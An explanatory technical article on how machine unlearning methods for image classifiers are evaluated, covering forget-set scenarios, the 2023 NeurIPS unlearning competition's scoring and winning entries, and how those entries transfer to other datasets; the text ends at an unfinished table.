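# Why machine unlearning methods that win competitions may fail in other forgetting scenarios

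## What unlearning is and which data a test asks a model to forget

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and much of the research since has used neural networks that classify images. To test a method, researchers pick some of the training data, run the method, and check whether the resulting model behaves as if it had never trained on that data. They might choose a set of unrelated images, every picture of a truck, or everything one person uploaded. A method may do well on one of these choices and badly on another, and a company that runs a model has little control over which data people will want removed.

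### Why anyone removes training data

Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to the erasure of their personal data, and in February 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) described it as one of the rights that people exercise most often. Deleting a record from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it. Shrishak (2025), in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report written for the EDPB but not its official position, argues that erasure requires deleting both the personal data and its influence on the model. Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023), in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, point out that an outsider may still be able to infer from a model that someone's data was used to train it, even after the data has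 been deleted from the database.

Copyright is another reason for unlearning. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the €250 million fine France imposed on Google for using publishers' content in its AI service without authorisation. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, Houghton (2026) reports that AI firms claim they can remove songs from a model after training, and questions whether they can.

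Unlearning can also target data that makes the model worse. Some of this data is mislabelled or out of date, and some is poisoned, meaning an attacker has tampered with it. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a benchmark of 23 unlearning methods, covers two kinds of poisoning. In label flipping, the attacker swaps the labels of some training images between pairs of classes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some images and gives them all the same false label, so the trained model later assigns that label to any image with the patch.

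These motives do not all lead to the same goal. A person who withdraws ten photographs wants their influence removed. An engineer who finds half of the backdoored images wants the whole backdoor removed, including the part that comes from images nobody has found. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use terms that would make the photographs a case of "untraining" and the backdoor a case of "unlearning". Usage in the field is almost the opposite. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term for language models, reserves "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of examples. Most of the tests discussed below follow that narrower meaning.

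### Original, retrained and unlearned models

Running a training procedure A on the training data D produces the original model, A(D). Someone then chooses a forget set S to remove, and the rest of the data, D∖S, is the retain set. Training from scratch on the retain set alone produces the retrained model, A(D∖S), which is the standard of comparison because it was never exposed to the forget set. Retraining is expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 once cost more than $100 million. An unlearning method U therefore starts from the original model and alters it to produce the unlearned model, U(A(D), S, D).

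How close must the unlearned model come to the retrained one? Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the data, so two retrained models will differ from each other as well. The formal definition compares probability distributions over models for this reason. For every collection R of possible models it requires

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. Roughly, whatever property an observer looks for in the finished model, it turns up about as often after unlearning as after retraining. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities and δ allows a little slack. When both are zero the distributions are identical, and researchers speak of exact unlearning. Anything looser is approximate unlearning.

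Exact unlearning of a neural network means retraining at least part of it. The best-known scheme, SISA, splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions. When a deletion request arrives, only the models whose shards held the data need retraining. The work therefore grows with the number of shards that contain forget-set data, and if all of them do, SISA takes as much computation as starting again. Approximate methods instead adjust the original model directly, for instance by training it a little longer on the retain set while increasing its error on the forget set. For most of these methods nobody knows ε and δ, so their quality has to be measured experimentally.

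In its general form, the definition's inequality must hold for any dataset and any forget set. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, the organisers' paper on the 2023 unlearning competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) fix one dataset and one forget set, and call their version a weaker notion. This is sensible for a contest, but a good score is then evidence about that one forget set, not the guarantee for all forget sets that the general definition requires.

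### The rule that picks the forget set

A scenario consists of the rule that selects the forget set, the size of that set, and the reason for removing the data. Six kinds of scenario cover most of what researchers test or might want to test.

| Scenario | Which data the forget set holds | A request it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Random forgetting | A uniform random sample from all classes | Unrelated users of a service each ask for deletion of their data |
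| Class-wise forgetting | Every training example of one or more classes | A person leaves a face-recognition system in which each person is a class |
| Partial-class forgetting | Some examples of one class, while the rest stay | One photographer withdraws dog pictures from a classifier that must still recognise dogs |
| Chosen by loss or memorisation | The examples that the original model fits best or worst, or depends on most | An engineer removes odd or mislabelled records |
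| Structured forgetting | Examples that share a person, group, source or attack | A publisher withdraws its catalogue, or a company purges poisoned images |
| Repeated requests | A series of forget sets, one after another | A company processes a new batch of deletions every few weeks |

In the fourth row, loss measures how wrong the model's output is on an example, and training tries to reduce it. The memorisation score, which Feldman introduced in 2020, is the probability that a model classifies an example correctly when that example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores close to one, because a model would answer "chair" only if it had trained on that picture. An ordinary picture of a truck scores close to zero, because the model can learn to classify it from other pictures of trucks. Triantafillou and colleagues observe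 that if a forget set holds only ordinary examples like this, the right way to match the retrained model is to leave the original model unchanged.

The same erasure request can remove a whole class or only part of one, depending on what the model does. In a face-recognition model, each person is a class, so erasing one person's data removes a whole class. If the model guesses ages from faces, as in the NeurIPS competition, that person's photographs are only a few of the items in one or more age groups. Real requests are also not a uniform random sample. Shrishak notes that some people are more likely than others to ask for deletion, and that the removals harm minority classes more.

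California already requires data brokers to process deletion requests on a repeating schedule. Residents can use the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* to tell every broker in the state's scheme to delete their personal information. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to process these requests at least once every 45 days, and the agency's *DROP for data brokers* lists a 30-day interval from January 2027. More than 300,000 Californians had signed up by August, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an advocacy group. The rule covers information in brokers' systems, but a company that applied the 45-day schedule to a trained model would run its unlearning method at least eight times a year, each time on a model that the previous run had already altered. *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting* (2025) addresses requests that arrive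 as a stream like this.

Many papers use a shorter list. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) recognises only class-wise forgetting and "random-subset" forgetting, and defines the latter as forgetting an arbitrary subset of the data. That definition covers nearly every row of the table, but a random draw will almost never produce one person's photographs or one attacker's images, so a test on a random draw provides little evidence about those cases. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds an "adversarial" forget set, chosen using a ranking computed once from the original model.

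The term "sample-level" also has two meanings in this literature. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses it for removing individual data points rather than classes, which *Erase at the Core* (2026) calls "sample-wise". Wang and colleagues use "sample-level" for scoring each example separately, by how far the model's response to it has moved from a memorised answer towards one that rests on generalisation. The choice of what to remove is independent of the choice of how to score it. An experimenter can remove a whole class and score each image separately, or remove scattered images and report a single average. From here on, sample-level evaluation refers only to scoring each example separately.

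### Accuracy and the gap to retraining

Most evaluations of image classifiers begin with three percentages. Retain accuracy is the share of the retain set that the model classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for held-out images, which were never in the training data. Both show whether unlearning has damaged the model. Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the model still classifies correctly.

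The three accuracies mean little without the retrained model's accuracies on the same data for comparison. The difference is the gap to retraining, and it should ideally be zero. Papers often combine several gaps into one number. *CoUn* (2025) averages the gaps in retain, forget and test accuracy and in a membership inference score. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides each accuracy gap by the retrained model's accuracy, subtracts the result from one, and multiplies the three resulting values together. This formula is undefined when the retrained model's accuracy is zero, as happens with forget accuracy when a whole class is removed.

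Suppose a model classifies all of its training images correctly. An experimenter removes 100 images at random and retrains. The retrained model classifies about 90 of the 100 correctly, because it has learned what cats and trucks look like from thousands of similar images. The experimenter then starts over, removes the whole truck class, and retrains. This model classifies none of 100 removed truck images correctly, because it had no training examples labeled "truck".

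An unlearning method that leaves forget accuracy at 90% in both cases meets the target for the random images but fails on the trucks. A method that lowers forget accuracy to 0% in both cases succeeds on the trucks, but it makes the model misclassify 90 random images that a model never trained on them would have classified correctly. These errors damage the model and may also reveal the removal, because an observer who sees the model fail on such easy images has reason to suspect tampering.

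Li and colleagues report real figures of this kind for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Their original model scored 100% on every forget set, so the last column shows the gap left by a method that does nothing.

| Forget set | Images removed | Retrained model's forget accuracy | Gap if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, all classes | 1,000 | 90.10% | 9.90 points |
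| One whole class | 5,000 | 0% | 100 points |
| Part of one class | 1,000 | 93.40% | 6.60 points |
| Lowest loss | 1,000 | 93.10% | 6.90 points |
| Highest loss | 1,000 | 67.30% | 32.70 points |

A gap of seven points would be a very good result for removing a whole class, but for removing part of a class, leaving the model unchanged would do at least as well. The benchmark calls the lowest-loss set the worst case and the highest-loss set the best case, on the theory that typical images are harder to erase. These labels look doubtful when judged by the gap in forget accuracy, because the typical images are the ones on which an unchanged model already has nearly the right accuracy.

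The target for test accuracy also depends on which data is removed. The retrained model scored 92.93% on the test images after random forgetting and 84.15% after a class was removed, because a tenth of the test images belonged to that class. The term "forget accuracy" can also refer to different data. When the removed data is defined by its label, *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for running such evaluations, measures accuracy on held-out images of the removed class to test whether the forgetting generalises. Random removal has no comparable held-out group, so the framework uses the removed training images themselves.

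Some papers treat low forget accuracy as the goal. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) says an effective method should reduce it substantially, and *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) gives zero as the ideal. Both papers study the removal of whole classes, where this goal is right because the retrained model also scores zero. The same goal is wrong for random or partial-class forgetting.

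### Membership inference

Accuracy measures only whether a model's answers are right. The model's confidence can also reveal which images it trained on, because it may be slightly higher on those images. A membership inference attack uses a model's output on an example to guess whether the example was in the training data. To judge unlearning, researchers test whether the attack can distinguish examples that a model trained on and then unlearned from examples it never trained on. If unlearned and retrained models had identical distributions, the best possible attack would be right half the time.

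A failed attack does not show that a model has forgotten the data. The attack may be weak, and Shrishak adds that a well-built model may resist such attacks even before unlearning. Attack scores, like accuracy, therefore need to be compared with the retrained model's. Li and colleagues tested retrained models, which had seen none of the images in the forget set, with an attack that looks only at whether the model's answer is correct. It labelled 100% of the forget set "unseen" when a class had been removed, but only 9.90% when the images to forget had been chosen at random. Triantafillou and colleagues consider attacks the wrong test when the aim is to remove a behaviour, because an attack can fail on every example in the forget set while the model keeps what it learned from similar examples elsewhere.

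Attacks also differ in how they classify examples. An average attack, which Hayes and colleagues call a population attack, applies one rule to all examples, such as a single confidence threshold. But a model gives high confidence to a plain photograph of a truck whether or not it trained on that photograph, and it may give middling confidence to a strange one even if it did. A per-example attack, such as U-LiRA, sets a separate rule for each image, based on the outputs of many unlearned models and many models that never trained on that image. In experiments on image and language models, Hayes and colleagues found that the average attacks common in the literature overstated the privacy that unlearning methods provide.

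## The 2023 NeurIPS competition: how it scored entries and what won

The first competition on machine unlearning ranked its entries with a per-example attack of this kind. It ran on the machine-learning contest site Kaggle from 11 September to 30 November 2023, and 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions. According to the NeurIPS (2023) event page, the lack of a standard evaluation protocol had held the field back, and the organisers hoped to supply one.

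### The task and the forget set

The organisers trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, to sort photographs of faces from the public CASIA-SURF dataset into ten age groups. They imagined that some of the people photographed then asked the model's operator to delete their data. Each team wrote a program that took the original model, the forget set, the retain set and some held-out validation images, and returned an unlearned model. The teams never saw the photographs, and Triantafillou and colleagues kept the details of their attacks secret so that nobody could tailor an entry to them. The competition's servers ran each program 512 times and rejected it if the runs took more than eight hours in total, or about 56 seconds per run. The organisers wanted unlearning to take no more than about a fifth as long as retraining.

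The forget set made up about 2% of the training data. The organisers divided the data by person, so all of a person's training photographs were in either the forget set or the retain set. Shibata, Murakami and Yamauchi (2025), in *An experimental study to compare the performance of machine unlearning methods*, report that the forget set covered 15 people out of 1,000. Only the first two of the ten age groups appeared in the forget set, and the vast majority of its images belonged to the first group, which was also by far the largest in the training data.

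The competition therefore tested structured forgetting of a few people, nearly all of whose images fell in the first age group, a class the model still had to recognise. Random forgetting would have been different, because a uniform random sample of the same size would have taken a photograph or two from each of several hundred people, across most of the age groups. Class-wise forgetting would have removed the whole first age group.

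When Shibata and colleagues rebuilt the task, their retrained model classified 95.8% of the test images correctly but only 85.6% of the forget set. The gap probably arose because the model was retrained without any photographs of the people in the forget set, while its training data did include other photographs of the people in the test images. An attack that compared the forget set with the test images would therefore find a difference even in a perfectly retrained model. The competition avoided this problem by comparing how unlearned and retrained models respond to the same image.

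When Pedregosa and Triantafillou announced the contest in June 2023, they planned to use several datasets of real faces, but the final version used one. During the contest, teams could see their scores for one division of the data into forget and retain sets. For the final ranking, the organisers divided the data again by the same rule with a new random seed. This guarded against entries that happened to suit one particular group of people, but it could not detect entries that worked only on this kind of forget set.

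### From an attack's mistakes to a score

The score is based on (ε, δ)-unlearning, in which a smaller ε means that unlearned and retrained models are harder to tell apart. The organisers estimated ε from an attack's errors in telling them apart.

For each image in the forget set, the organizers measured how confident each of 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained models was in the correct age group. They rescaled these confidences to bring their distribution closer to a bell curve. An attack here is a rule for guessing from a rescaled confidence whether the model was unlearned or retrained. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that the rule labels "retrained". The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it labels "unlearned".

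If ε and δ are small, no rule can keep both rates low. To see why, let R be the set of outputs that the rule labels "retrained". A retrained model's output falls in R with probability 1 − FNR, and an unlearned model's output falls in R with probability FPR. The definition's first inequality then becomes

1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying the second inequality to the outputs outside R gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ

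Solving each line for ε and keeping the larger answer gives the smallest ε that is consistent with the attack's success:

ε = max{ log[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }

The organisers tried many rules on each image and kept the largest estimate of ε, because a weak attack would make any method look good. Some rules assigned everything above a single threshold to one kind of model, while others assigned everything between two thresholds to the kind with the more tightly clustered outputs. The organisers found the two-threshold rules important because no single threshold could separate some unlearned models' confidence values from those of the retrained models. They set ε to infinity when a rule separated the two kinds of model perfectly. If only one of the two error rates was zero, they discarded the rule because they assumed more runs would have revealed an error.

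Each image then earned points according to its ε:

H = 2 / 2^n, where n = floor(ε / 0.5)

and "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. Suppose the best rule for one photograph mislabels 10% of the unlearned models and 20% of the retrained models, and take δ as zero. The two candidates for ε are log(0.9 / 0.2) ≈ 1.50 and log(0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 2.08. The larger one counts, so n = 4 and the photograph earns 2/16 = 0.125 points.

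That formula comes from the organisers' 2024 paper. Their earlier scoring document, *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), starts n at 1 instead of 0, so the same photograph earns 0.0625. The two versions differ by a factor of two for every image, so they produce the same ranking. The table below uses the 2023 version. Its last column shows how often an attack would be wrong at each level if it made both kinds of mistake equally often and δ were zero.

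| ε for one image | Points | Attack's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 38–50% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 27–38% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 18–27% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.125 | 12–18% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0.0625 | 8–12% |

The average number of points over the forget set is the forgetting quality, F. The final score adjusts it for accuracy:

Score = F × (retain accuracy, unlearned / retrained) × (test accuracy, unlearned / retrained)

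Under the 2023 formula, a method that matched retraining would score about 1, but the leading entries scored about 0.1 or less. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, by the eighth-placed team (Ahn, Lee and colleagues), reports an average of 0.094 for their better algorithm and 0.046 for the organisers' baseline. If every image had the same ε, a score near 0.1 would mean an ε between about 1.5 and 2.5, where an attack is right roughly 80 to 90% of the time. Under the 2024 formula, the same score would mean a still higher ε. Even the best entries produced models that were easy to tell from retrained ones.

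### What the formula favoured

The formula gives forgetting far more weight than accuracy. Lowering an image's ε by 0.5 doubles its points, while a model with nine-tenths of the retrained model's test accuracy loses only a tenth of its score. When Shibata and colleagues re-ran the top five entries, the highest-scoring method had a test accuracy of 86.1%, nearly ten percentage points below retraining. Many operators would not give up that much accuracy for better forgetting. The formula also doesn't cap the accuracy ratios, so a model gains points for being more accurate than the retrained one, even though any difference from retraining is a fault under the definition.

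A good entry also had to produce different models from one run to the next. Retrained models differ from one another, so an unlearning method that gives nearly the same model each time is easy to tell apart from them. Ahn and colleagues reset the layers selected by Fisher information, a standard measure of importance. This scored 0.0486, slightly below fine-tuning alone at 0.0496, while resetting randomly chosen layers scored 0.0617. They attribute the difference to the importance measure selecting the same layers every time. To save computation, the competition started all 512 runs from a single original model, which made variety harder to achieve.

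The definition of unlearning justifies this demand, because it compares distributions of models. But an operator who handles a deletion request ends up with one model, and extra variation between hypothetical runs can raise the score without removing any more of the forgotten data from that model.

### How the leading entries worked

Most of the leading entries combined an erase phase with a repair phase. The erase phase changes the original model so that it loses what it learned from the forget set. This usually lowers the model's accuracy on other data too, so the repair phase trains it on the retain set to restore that accuracy. Repair also erases a little, because a network gradually loses what it no longer trains on, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The organisers' baseline relied on this effect alone and trained the original model for one more pass through the retain set. *Machine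 Unlearning*, a set of slides by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues that includes the teams' own descriptions of their methods, reports that 40% of the leaderboard beat this baseline. The descriptive names used below for the entries come from *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024).

The winning method, Forget-Contrast-Strengthen (FCS), begins with one pass over the forget set that pushes the model towards giving all ten age groups equal probability. It then runs eight rounds of two steps each. The first step trains the model to make its outputs for forget-set images unlike its outputs for randomly chosen retain-set images, and the second is an ordinary training pass over the retain set. The team used larger batches to fit eight rounds into the time limit instead of six.

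The first pass of FCS aims to make the model give every age group equal probability, which amounts to guessing. A retrained model gets about 86% of these faces right, so FCS can match it only if the later rounds bring the model's confidence back up to the right level and no further. That balance depends on the data, so FCS may not match retraining as well when the data changes.

Masked-Small-Gradients (MSG), the runner-up, resets some of the convolutional weights, the numbers in the small grids that a network uses to detect patterns in an image. It first computes the gradient of each weight, meaning the direction and strength with which training would change it, once for the forget set and once for an equally large sample of the retain set. The 30% of weights with the smallest difference between the two gradients get new random values. The method then trains the model on the retain set, changing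 the remaining convolutional weights at a tenth of the normal rate. The team reasoned that if training on either set would change a weight in the same direction, further training on the retain set would preserve the information from the forget set stored in that weight.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), at the same university, developed this idea further in *Weight initialization based on gradient similarity for versatile machine unlearning*. They compared several ways of choosing which weights to reset when the forget set was a whole class. Their own method, resetting the weights with the most similar gradients, kept the model close to a retrained one throughout the repair phase. With every other choice, including a random one, the model drifted away again as repair went on. However, their method showed the same drift when the forget set was a random sample or part of a class. In those scenarios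 the retain set contains images much like the forgotten ones, and training on them can bring the forgotten information back.

The third-placed entry, Confuse-Finetune-Weaken (CFW), adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to convolutional weights. It then repairs the model with four training passes, adding a very small amount of noise before the last one. During repair, each image from the largest age group counts twenty times as much as an image from any other group. The team wrote this weighting for the competition's ten classes and their sizes, so it can't carry over to a dataset with different classes. The weighting may not have mattered much, because the score fell by less than the margin of error when the organisers replaced it with unweighted training.

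Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize (PRMQ), which placed fourth, resets all but the largest 1% of weights, by absolute value, in the convolutional and final layers. It then trains on the retain set for slightly more than three passes, while keeping the model's uncertainty on retain-set images close to that of the original model. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. PRMQ resembles retraining from scratch, except that it keeps a few of the original weights and trains very briefly. In the organisers' later analysis, PRMQ had the highest F of all the methods, but the adjustment for accuracy lowered its score the most.

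The team in fifth place used two separate methods. One, which Cadet and colleagues call Convolution-Transpose (CT), swaps the rows and columns of every small grid of convolutional weights, then trains the model on the retain set. The swap keeps the weights' values but changes the orientation of the patterns they detect. The team hoped this would disrupt the model's memory of particular images while keeping generally useful features. The other method trains the model on artificial labels so that its errors on the forget set resemble those of a retrained model.

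The fifth-placed team then used one of the two methods on 246 of the 512 runs and the other on the remaining 266. On the public leaderboard, transposition alone scored 0.072 and artificial labels alone scored 0.071, while the better mixture scored 0.079 in the final ranking. These scores come from different forget sets, so they don't establish that mixing helped. Using different methods on different runs makes sense only when one score covers many runs. The organisers could not reproduce this entry and left it out of their analysis, so the evidence on CT comes mainly from later tests by others.

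The sixth- to eighth-place entries followed the same general pattern. The sixth reset the first and last layers. The seventh reset the last layer and added noise to nine randomly chosen ones. The eighth, by Ahn and colleagues, reset randomly chosen layers, trained the model to reproduce the original model's outputs on the retain set, and repeated this cycle three or four times.

Most of these methods never use the forget set. The noise in CFW, the resetting in PRMQ, the transposition in CT and the erase phases of the sixth, seventh and eighth entries do not depend on which images someone wants removed. A different forget set changes only the retain set used for repair. This could help a method work on other forget sets, because it isn't fitted to particular images. It also means the team decides in advance how much of the model to destroy, and the competition gave them only one size and kind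 of forget set to base that decision on.

### How the entries compared with older methods

After the contest, the organisers compared seven of the top eight entries with five published methods on the same faces, using 1,024 runs instead of 512. They tested up to 27 hyperparameter combinations for each published method and kept the one with the highest final score. Several competition entries still beat the published methods, both on F alone and on the final score.

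Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern using Kaggle's own scoring system. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.061. SCRUB, a published method that raises the model's error on the forget set while training it on the retain set, scored 0.060. SalUn, which trains the model on random labels for the forget set but changes only the weights most sensitive to that data, scored 0.063. Their refinement of MSG scored 0.087. The fine-tuning baseline is well above the 0.046 that Ahn and colleagues measured, so these scores are comparable only within a study.

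The comparison favours the competition entries in one respect, because their teams had spent up to eleven weeks improving them against this exact score, while the inventors of the older methods had aimed at other measures. Ahn and colleagues, for example, compared types of image noise, loss functions, numbers of cycles and lists of layers to leave unchanged, and their score rose step by step from 0.050 to 0.097. The organisers acknowledge this advantage, which is why they chose such generous settings for the published methods.

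Most earlier papers reported the gap in forget accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, which often disagrees with F, the competition's measure of forgetting quality. Triantafillou and colleagues found that several methods with similar gaps had very different values of F. Fine-tuning did badly on both measures, with a forget accuracy of 93.6% against 85.6% for retraining, but among the better methods the gap was a poor predictor of forgetting quality.

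Shibata and colleagues ran the top five entries on CIFAR-10 with a forget set of 2% of the data. Their results show that forget accuracy and the competition's score can rank two entries in opposite order. FCS came within 1.3 points of the retrained model's forget accuracy but scored 0.0004. MSG was 5.1 points away but scored 0.017, about 40 times as much, with the same test accuracy. An attack could recognise the FCS models because their confidence values were bunched in a narrow range, even though they got nearly as many answers right as the retrained model. Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide large differences between single examples.

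The organisers also tried a simple membership inference attack, which looks for differences between the losses on the forget set and the test set. The competition entries again appeared to beat fine-tuning, but their ranking changed and PRMQ no longer stood out. The margins of error were too wide for a firm conclusion.

### Moving the entries to other data

To see how easily others could reuse the entries, the organisers ran them on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, with each image labelled by writer. They cut the collection to 30,400 images, the size of the face dataset, and again divided the training data by person, with 467 images in the forget set and 23,853 in the retain set. They made the new task as similar as possible to the old one to give the hyperparameters the best chance of still working.

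Only some of the leading entries stayed ahead of the published methods. When the organisers kept the hyperparameters used for the faces, PRMQ did best by a wide margin. They then tried light tuning, with three values for each of three hyperparameters. After tuning, a simple published method called Random Label beat some of the top competition entries. It trains the model on random labels for the forget set, then repairs it by training on the retain set. For FCS, the winner of the contest, the organisers found no good settings in the range they searched.

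The organisers caution that more extensive tuning might improve a method that did badly and might change the ranking. That is fair as a point about each method's best possible performance, but an operator can't tune extensively for every deletion request. Judging a setting by the competition's score requires hundreds of retrained models, and the purpose of unlearning is to avoid retraining even one. Triantafillou and colleagues add that an operator could reasonably test a method once and then use it on many forget sets, but only with strong evidence that its performance won't change unexpectedly on new ones.

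Shibata and colleagues tested part of this by varying the dataset and the size of the forget set. The table lists the final scores.

| Entry | Faces, 2% removed | Faces, 0.5% removed | CIFAR-10, 2% removed | CIFAR-10, 0.5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCS | 0.081 | 0.012 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 |
| MSG | 0.074 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| CFW | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| PRMQ | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
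| CT | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

PRMQ had the highest score on the faces when the forget set was 2% of the data and the lowest when it was 0.5%. MSG came third on the faces at 2% and first on CIFAR-10 at both sizes. The exact order is not very reliable, because the study was small, gave no margins of error, tuned only the settings of the repair phase and stopped each method when its accuracy levelled off. The collapse of FCS on CIFAR-10 is more convincing, because the organisers also failed to find good settings on FEMNIST, and Cadet and colleagues also found the competition's best method less reliable on other datasets and architectures. PRMQ transferred best to FEMNIST but did poorly on CIFAR-10, so success on one additional dataset is weak evidence of success on the next.

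The FEMNIST test used new images and classes, but the forget set was still about 2% of the training data and still consisted of everything from a few people. The organisers list as limitations that they studied only two unlearning problems, with one architecture and one training procedure, and they ask for tests on other types of forget set. Before the contest began, they had declined to guarantee in the scoring document of the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition that the results would be "indicative of the fitness of the algorithms to perform unlearning in other settings".

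## What published studies test, and why removing a whole class is easy

The competition used an unusual forget set, a few people within one large age group. Most researchers who propose an unlearning method test it on random forgetting, class-wise forgetting or both.

### The two standard tests

Before building their benchmark, Li and colleagues reviewed papers published between 2019 and 2024 at leading security, machine-learning and computer-vision venues. They kept the 49 that proposed an unlearning procedure for deep image classifiers and tested it with stated metrics. They concluded that earlier research had focused mainly on random and class-wise forgetting, which they call "the simplest scenarios". They don't say how many papers tested each scenario, so this is their judgement rather than a count.

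They counted 28 of the 49 papers (57.1%) that supplied code and 15 (30.6%) that did not. They describe the other six (12.2%) as purely theoretical, even though their selection rules required experiments. Only 12 of the 28 code releases had full instructions, and some needed debugging before they would run. The papers also used different networks, datasets, data splits and metrics. To find out how a published method handles a new kind of forget set, researchers usually have to run it themselves, which for many of these methods means writing the code from scratch.

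*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) lists the tests used in eight earlier papers. Six removed a single class, and a seventh removed between one and ten classes. All eight used a ResNet-18, and the largest dataset had about 110,000 images.

Some newer papers still follow this pattern. Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, tested the removal of a uniform random sample and of a whole class. *CoUn* did the same in 2025. In July 2026, *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* compared its method with 14 baselines on only these two tasks. Other papers differ, such as the 2026 paper on statistical roughness, which used an adversarial forget set. These examples are too few to show how common the pattern is.

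*SUPREME*, the evaluation framework released in June 2026, offers the same choice. Its "targeted" scenario removes every example with a given class or sub-class label, and its other scenario removes a random sample. Users have to write code to add other scenarios.

Under the framework's definitions, the two standard tests can be run on any labelled dataset. The experimenter only has to choose a label to remove, or a percentage of examples to remove at random and a seed that makes the draw repeatable. A test that removes one person's photographs needs a record of who appears in each picture, which CIFAR-10 doesn't have. For a test that removes the examples with the highest loss, the experimenter needs a trained original model to choose the forget set.

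Researchers also keep the default forget sets so that they can compare their results with earlier work. *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning* (Huang, Foo and Liu, 2024) uses the evaluation setting of the SalUn paper, with random forget sets of 10% and 50%. A researcher who chose a new kind of forget set would have to rerun every rival method on it, and probably retune them too. With class-wise forgetting, researchers also know before retraining anything that the right forget accuracy is zero. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* studies whole classes partly because labels make success easier to assess.

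### Which task is harder

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to forget random examples or a whole class. Huang and colleagues tested random forgetting because they considered it the most challenging and realistic scenario. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, also consider individual examples harder to forget than a class, because the forgotten and retained examples may share a class and look alike. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* describes class removal as more demanding, since the model must lose its ability to recognise an entire category. Li and colleagues call both tasks the simplest.

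Some of this disagreement arises because the method papers compare random forgetting with class removal, while Li and colleagues compare both with scenarios such as removing poisoned data. Random forgetting could be harder than class removal but easier than the other scenarios.

Di and colleagues tested the same methods on removing a class and on removing a random sample, each a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, so the results can be compared fairly directly. When the removed data was a class, SCRUB classified 0% of it correctly, the same as the retrained model. When it was a random sample, SCRUB still classified 99.6% of it correctly, against 92.3% for retraining. Random Label scored 0.01% on the class and 98.1% on the random sample. Both methods erased the class almost perfectly but barely changed the model's answers on the random sample. The researchers' own method came much closer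 to retraining on the random sample, at 93.5%, but its test accuracy was 89.4%, against 92.9% for the retrained model.

*SUPREME* reports an error in the other direction on Pins Face Recognition, a collection of 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities. With a ResNet-18, Random Label exactly matched retraining when the forget set was one celebrity, which is one class. When the forget set was a random 0.1% of the training images, the method's forget accuracy averaged 49 points below the retrained model's over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points. That forget set holds at most 18 photographs, so a single photograph changes forget accuracy by more than five points. The average is therefore imprecise, but the contrast with the exact match on whole-class removal is large.

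Class removal requires a much larger change to the model's predictions than random forgetting does, but the change is easier to specify because the model should never give a forgotten image its old label. In random forgetting, an unlearning method has to reproduce the retrained model's few mistakes without knowing in advance which images the retrained model would misclassify.

### What fine-tuning achieves

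*CoUn* gives the clearest example of how easy class removal can be. Its experiment removed the truck class from CIFAR-10 and recorded how the resulting models labeled truck images. The retrained model labeled 69.3% of them automobiles, 13.5% airplanes and 12.6% ships. Fine-tuning, which continues training the original model on the retain set, gave 70.3%, 12.4% and 13.1%. Neither model labeled any of them trucks, and the average difference across the four labels was 0.65 percentage points.

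When the forget set was a random tenth of the data, the average difference for the forgotten trucks was only 0.32 points, half as large as after class removal. This seems to contradict the paper's claim that class removal is the simpler task, but the original model was already close to the target in random forgetting, because the retrained model still recognised 97.4% of the forgotten trucks. If the original model labelled every training truck correctly, leaving it unchanged would give an average difference of about 49 points after class removal and only 1.1 after random forgetting. Fine-tuning closes roughly 99% of the first difference and 72% of the second.

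Other studies found that fine-tuning removes a class much less completely. The right result in every row of this table is 0%.

| Study | What was removed | Images still given the removed label |
|---|---|---|
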